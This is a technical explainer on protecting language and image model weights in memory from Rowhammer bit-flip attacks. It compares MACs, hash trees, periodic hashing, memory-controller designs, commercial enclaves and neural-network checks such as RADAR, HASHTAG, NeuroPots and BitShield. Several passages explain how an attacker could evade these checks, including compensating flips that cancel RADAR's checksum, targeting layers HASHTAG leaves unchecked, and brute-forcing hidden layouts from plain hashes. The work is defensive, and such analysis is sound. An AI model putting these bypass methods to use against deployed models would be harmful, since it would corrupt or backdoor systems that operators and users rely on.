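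Without the key, nobody can compute the right tag for altered data, so the defender can store the tag next to the data in the same vulnerable memory. An altered block matches its old t-bit tag with a probability of about 2^−t, which is 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit tag and 1 in 70 trillion for a 46-bit tag.

A valid tag shows that the key holder once produced this block, but not that the block is current. An attacker can therefore pass the check by restoring an old block together with its old tag, an attack called a replay. Replays matter little for weights, because weights normally stay the same after loading and Rowhammer can't write back a whole old block.

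A hash tree detects replays as well. For four blocks A, B, C and D, the defender builds it from the bottom up:

1. Hash each block, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. Hash these values in pairs, which gives ab and cd.
3. Hash ab and cd together, which gives the root.

The defender needs safe storage only for the root. To check block C, the defender hashes it, combines that hash with d, combines the result with ab, and compares the final hash with the stored root. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights fills 7 GB, or about 1.7 million pages. Its tree has 21 levels above the pages, so checking one page takes 22 short hash computations instead of a pass over all 7 GB.

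Cryptographic integrity checks need a working checker, a reference or root that is safe from tampering, and, for a MAC, a secret key. Their guarantees don't depend on a hidden layout or on random faults being harmless. An attacker facing a 32-bit MAC would set off billions of alarms on average before one altered block passed the check, whereas wrong guesses at a hidden layout usually go unnoticed. However, a check covers only the data it reads, at the moment it reads them.

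### Checking the file when it loads

A model's publisher can sign the file by hashing it and applying a private key to the hash. The loader verifies the signature with the matching public key, and this check reveals a corrupted or tampered download. Once the weights are in memory, nothing repeats the check, so a later bit flip goes unnoticed.

Remote attestation, by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it is running, has the same gap. The usual schemes measure software and rely on memory to keep its contents.

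### Hashing the weights at intervals

A background process can rehash the weights in memory, for example once a minute. If an attacker flips bits just after one check, a service that answers ten requests per second would give about 600 answers from the damaged model before the next check.

The cost depends on how fast the machine can hash. As part of their work on a cheaper checksum, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, simulated an eight-core embedded processor that checked ResNet-18 with a CRC, a common code for detecting transmission errors. The CRC added 0.317 seconds for about 11.6 MB of weights, which is 37 MB per second. A server core with built-in instructions for SHA-256 is much faster, and the table assumes 2 GB per second for it:

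| Checking speed | Time for 7 GB | Share of each minute |
|---|---|---|
| 37 MB/s (CRC, simulated embedded processor) | 190 s | over 100% |
| 2 GB/s (SHA-256, one server core) | 3.5 s | 5.8% |
| 64 GB/s (SHA-256, 32 server cores) | 0.11 s | 0.2% |

One check per minute therefore takes little of a server's computing capacity, but a full check for every generated token would take far more. At 50 tokens per second, it would have to cover 350 GB per second, which would occupy 175 cores.

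If the weights are on a graphics card, the card has to do the hashing, because copying 7 GB to the CPU for each token would take too long. Generating a token for a single user takes about as long as reading all the weights once. Reading them again to hash them would therefore roughly double the time per token, even if the hash arithmetic took no time.

The defender could also check a random 1% of the pages at every token, using a separate reference for each page. If an attack has altered 13 pages, the chance of finding at least one of them is 12% at the first token and 93% within 20 tokens. If it has altered only one page, the chance of finding it reaches 50% after 69 tokens. Each check covers 70 MB, which takes 35 milliseconds on one server core or about one millisecond on 32 cores. The attacker must not be able to predict which pages will be checked next.

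### Checking every read from memory

Hardware can check each block whenever the processor fetches it from memory, which leaves an attacker no interval to exploit. Two research designs store a message authentication code (MAC) in the extra bits that error-correcting memory already has. Error-correcting DDR4 has 64 of these bits for every 64 bytes of data.

*SafeGuard* (Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues, 2022) uses 46 of these bits for the MAC and the other 18 to repair common hardware errors. A second version, for servers whose memory must survive the failure of a whole chip, has room for a 32-bit MAC. The average slowdown was 0.7%. SafeGuard lets the system detect corruption that would otherwise be silent, but it doesn't prevent bit flips.

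The design by Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, in *CSI:Rowhammer*, has a 56-bit MAC and eight parity bits that help to locate errors. It works as follows:

1. When the processor writes a block, the memory controller computes the MAC from the data, the block's physical address and a key that the processor draws at random at each start.
2. When the processor reads the block, the controller recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one.
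3. If they differ, the controller looks for a single bit flip that would explain the difference, and undoes it.
4. If it finds none, the operating system takes over. It reloads the page from disk if the page is an unmodified part of a file. Otherwise, it tries combinations of flips until the MAC matches.

Finding five bit flips in 32 bytes took less than 300 milliseconds. Reloading from disk works for any number of flips and suits model weights that a program maps directly from a file. In simulation, the design added less than 0.75% to running time.

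The search in the last step slightly weakens the guarantee, because every combination the system tries is another chance of a false match. There are 8.8 billion ways to flip five of 256 bits. If the system tried them all, the chance of a wrong one matching a 56-bit MAC would be about 1 in 8 million. The parity bits rule out most combinations, so the real risk is smaller.

Both designs protect weights, code and page tables, since they check everything in main memory. That should stop Rowhammer attacks that take over a machine by altering its page tables. But the memory controller computes a valid MAC for every ordinary write, so an attacker who gains write access some other way can still change the model. Only a reference computed from the original weights would reveal the change.

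### What current processors and graphics cards check

Commercial products offer less than these designs. Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program from the rest of the machine, originally protected a small region of memory, at first 128 MB, with encryption, MACs and a tree whose root stayed on the chip. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out that SGX stores its MACs in a separate area of memory, so checking them requires extra memory accesses and slows the system. When Intel brought SGX to larger server processors, with protected regions of many gigabytes, it left out the tree.

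Intel's TDX isolates whole virtual machines and has two integrity modes. The cryptographic mode stores a 28-bit MAC with each 64-byte block, so an altered block has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The logical mode only records whether a block belongs to a protected virtual machine and does not detect bit flips. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts memory and controls which software may write to a page, but it keeps no MAC of the page's contents.

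Nvidia's H100, the company's first graphics card with a confidential-computing mode, encrypts data sent between the processor and the card. It does not encrypt the card's own memory, which it protects with access control and ordinary error correction. An operator who rents "confidential" hardware therefore may not get a cryptographic check of the weights at every read.

### Partial checks built for neural networks

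Software checks for neural networks save time by using short checksums or covering only part of the model. They need no new hardware but give weaker guarantees than a MAC.

RADAR divides each layer into groups of up to several hundred weights, taken from scattered positions. It reverses the sign of some of them according to a secret 16-bit key and adds them all up. From the sum M, it keeps only two bits:

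⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2.

Suppose the sum is 300, which gives the bits 0 and 1. Flipping the highest bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123. The sum falls to 172 and the bits become 1 and 0, so the check detects the change. But if the attacker also turns a −20 in the same group into 108, the sum returns to 300 and the check passes. The secret signs and scattered grouping are meant to keep an attacker from picking such pairs.

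On average, RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten flips that the progressive bit search chose in ResNet-18. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which does limited damage because most weights are already close to zero. With groups of 512, accuracy recovered from 0.18% to 60.7%, compared with 69.8% for the undamaged model. The check increased running time by 1.8% for ResNet-18 and 5.3% for ResNet-20.

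The two-bit version detects changes to lower bits less reliably. Li and colleagues argue that this matters little because an attack limited to the second-highest bits needed about 30 flips on ResNet-20 instead of 10. GPUThor has since shown that 30 flips are no longer many, so a defender would want the three-bit version that Li and colleagues also propose.

*HASHTAG* checks only a few layers but reads every weight in them. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) use a Pearson hash, which starts from a table T with the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight x, it updates an 8-bit value h:

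new h = T[h ⊕ x],

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Because T never maps two numbers to the same result, changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights in the layer change, their effects cancel out with a probability of 1 in 256. A MAC of the same length would have those odds even for a single change, but it would also withstand an attacker who tries to compute a match. HASHTAG relies for this on reading the weights in a secret order.

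With HASHTAG, the defender ranks a model's layers by how sensitive the model is to changes in them, then checks hashes of the one to five most sensitive. This detected every attack in 50 runs on each of six image classifiers, with no false alarms. An earlier detector that used a trained classifier instead of a hash had wrongly flagged 12% of undamaged ResNet-20 models. HASHTAG took at most 1.8 milliseconds per run of the model, less than 1% of the running time on an embedded graphics chip.

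Fifty detections out of 50 for a given network are still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The tests also used the standard progressive bit search, which does not avoid the checked layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar, however, assume an attacker who knows which layers are checked. Such an attacker could flip bits in the unchecked layers, which make up 18 of the 20 layers in ResNet-20.

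*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tries to influence where the attacker strikes by planting "honey neurons", deliberately sensitive neurons that a search for damaging bits is likely to choose. The defender then needs to check only these neurons and can restore them from a clean copy. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, NeuroPots stopped every weight attack, but it increased running time by 3.9% and reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Yan and colleagues report a time overhead of 9.7% on CIFAR-10. Honey neurons can attract attacks that rank bits by their gradients, but not attacks like CoarseHammer, which picks tensors by their size and number format.

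### Checking code as well

Code needs its own integrity check, but that check is also code, so a fault can disable it. Chen and colleagues point out that a bit flip that ends a function early also skips any checksum comparison later in that function, however sound the checksum is.

The BitShield defence has two parts. Before each layer, it computes a checksum of the code and stops the program if the value is wrong. For every input, it also computes a gradient in the last layer that describes how the answer would have to change to become a random guess, and raises an alarm if the gradient's size is outside the range seen in training. This calculation uses numbers that BitShield has scrambled with the correct code checksum. If the code has changed, the numbers unscramble wrongly and the result is likely to trigger the alarm, so an attacker can't get around the defence by skipping one comparison.

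In simulated attacks by an adversary who knew the defence, BitShield reduced the success rate from 98.8% to 2.5%. None of the attacks on code succeeded, but 7.5% of those on weights did. When the attacker could avoid up to 90% of the weight bits that most affected the alarm, about 15% succeeded. In roughly a third of the attempts, the attacker found no usable bits to flip, so the 2.5% success rate does not reflect detection alone. The average slowdown was 2.5%.

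BitShield's checksum, Adler-32, has no key. It uses plain sums, so four flips of the same bit position in suitably spaced bytes, two from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, can leave it unchanged. Finding four such flips that also do what the attacker wants would be difficult, but it wouldn't require knowing a secret. Yan and colleagues also object that the gradient part of BitShield doesn't work for quantised models whose gradients cannot be computed.

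### Copies instead of checksums

Many of the checks built for neural networks leave out the high-precision tensors, which earlier researchers considered too small for Rowhammer to hit. Their small size also makes it practical to store several copies. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) keeps three copies and takes a majority vote, which both detects and repairs the damage. This added 0.3% to the running time on average and at most 8.2% to the model's size.

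A majority vote among three copies fails only if the same bit flips in at least two of them. At the rate GPUThor reached on the RTX A6000, about one bit in 75,000 is flippable. If the copies are placed independently, the chance that a given bit is flippable in at least two of them is about 5 in 10 billion.

Checking a model's outputs against a second network is less useful. DeepDyve runs a small checker network alongside the main one and repeats the calculation if their outputs differ. Repeating helps if the fault was temporary, but a bit flipped by Rowhammer is still wrong the second time. Abumandour and colleagues found that DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs after a CoarseHammer attack but could not restore the correct answers.

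The main figures side by side, from different networks and test conditions:

| Check | What it reads | Result | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All 8-bit weights, mainly their highest bits | 96% of flips detected (ResNet-18) | 1.8–5.3% |
| HASHTAG | One to five layers | 100% of attacks detected | under 1% |
| NeuroPots | Planted neurons | 100% of weight attacks stopped | 3.9% or 9.7% |
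| BitShield | Code, and the weights' effect on answers | 97.5% of attacks stopped | 2.5% |
| Three copies | High-precision tensors | Repairs flips in any one copy | 0.3% |
| SafeGuard | All of main memory | 1 altered block in 2^46 or 2^32 passes | 0.7% |
| CSI:Rowhammer | All of main memory | 1 altered block in 2^56 passes | under 0.75% |

### Encryption without a MAC

Memory encryption keeps an attacker from planning a useful change to the data, but the attacker can still corrupt it. Systems such as SEV-SNP encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. If one bit of an encrypted block flips, the whole block decrypts to random data, with about half of its 128 bits changed. The attacker can choose which block to hit but can't control the result. Layout randomisation hides the position of the flip instead of changing its effect.

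This is good protection against targeted attacks. A backdoor needs particular weights to take particular values, and the attacker can't produce them by scrambling blocks. (In counter mode, another way of encrypting, a flipped bit in the encrypted data flips exactly the same bit in the decrypted data, so encryption alone gives no protection at all.)

Block encryption can increase the damage from untargeted attacks. A block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and a single bit flip replaces them all with random values. If the weights were close to zero, the total squared change is about five times that of flipping the highest bit of one weight. With 16-bit floating-point weights, a block holds eight. Each has an even chance of ending up with its top exponent bit set, so at least one of the eight does in 99.6% of cases. Almost any flip in an encrypted block therefore leaves some weight with that bit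 set, whereas without encryption the attacker would have to hit that bit directly.

The same is true of 32-bit biases, where one flip scrambles four biases and almost certainly disables their channels. In code, 16 bytes of random instructions will most likely crash the program.

### After the alarm

The system still needs a way to respond when an integrity check finds an error. Stopping the service prevents wrong answers but, as with watching for crashes, lets an attacker take the service offline. Jang and colleagues demonstrated this on SGX in 2017 with an attack they called SGX-Bomb, in which a single flipped bit in the protected memory locked up the processor until someone restarted the machine.

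The service can continue if the defender has a clean copy and knows which part to replace. With one hash over the whole model, the defender learns only that something has changed and must reload all 7 GB, which takes 1.4 seconds at 5 GB per second. With a hash tree or a MAC for each page, the defender can find and replace the damaged 4 KiB. The attacker can hammer the same cell again after a repair, so the operator should also stop using the affected physical page or move the model to another machine.

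The checker needs protection too. A bit flip in a stored reference value causes a false alarm rather than a missed attack, but enough false alarms also disrupt the service. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the reference hashes are in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them. CSI:Rowhammer reserves a small on-chip memory for its error-handling code, since a flip there would make repair impossible. Software checks on ordinary machines have no such memory, unless they run in a protected environment or on a separate machine.

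### Keeping the attacker's rows away

A defender can also try to prevent the flips. Yan and colleagues mention two designs that separate the attacker's memory from everyone else's. ZebRAM surrounds every row that contains data with guard rows, which take the bit flips instead. Siloz places virtual machines in separate groups of subarrays, so hammering in one group doesn't disturb another.

Isolation reduces the need for both hidden layouts and integrity checks, but it depends on knowing how far the disturbance reaches. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues cite Half-Double, an attack that flips bits two rows away, so it gets past defences that protect only the adjacent rows.

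### Combining checks with a random layout

A randomised model no longer matches the hash of the original file, because its weights have moved and it contains dummies. The defender can either compute the reference hash after randomising the layout or have the checker restore the weights to their original order before hashing them.

Computing new references after each draw is simple and also covers the dummies, which matters because a flip in an identity layer can damage the model. For 7 GB, this takes one server core 3.5 seconds at every renewal. Checking the weights in their original order lets one reference work for every layout, but the checker then needs the secret record of the layout, which could then leak from the checker too. The checker would also have to check the dummies separately.

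An ordinary hash can reveal the layout. An attacker with the original model can construct each possible layout of a page, hash it, and compare the result with the stored reference hash. With a few hundred possibilities for a page, this takes well under a second and needs no bit flips. The references should therefore be MACs, or stay as secret as the layout.

A safe order is to verify the original file's signature, choose the random layout, load the weights, and then compute a MAC for each page of the rearranged data. In memory like CSI:Rowhammer's, the hardware computes the MACs automatically. But the rearranged pages no longer match any file on disk, so the operating system can't reload a damaged page unless the defender has saved a copy of the new layout.

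Periodic checks gain the most from a hidden layout. Suppose the defender checks every minute and draws a new layout after each alarm, while an attacker guesses the target's position once a minute. Every miss is then detected, and the attacker can't use it to rule out positions. If the target has 256 possible positions, the attacker needs about 177 guesses for an even chance of a hit. Each guess sets off an alarm, and the damage from a hit lasts only until the next check.

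If the system checks a message authentication code (MAC) on every memory read, randomising the layout adds almost no protection against bit flips in memory, because the check detects them at any address. Randomisation helps most on hardware that lacks this check, including the graphics cards that run most large models.
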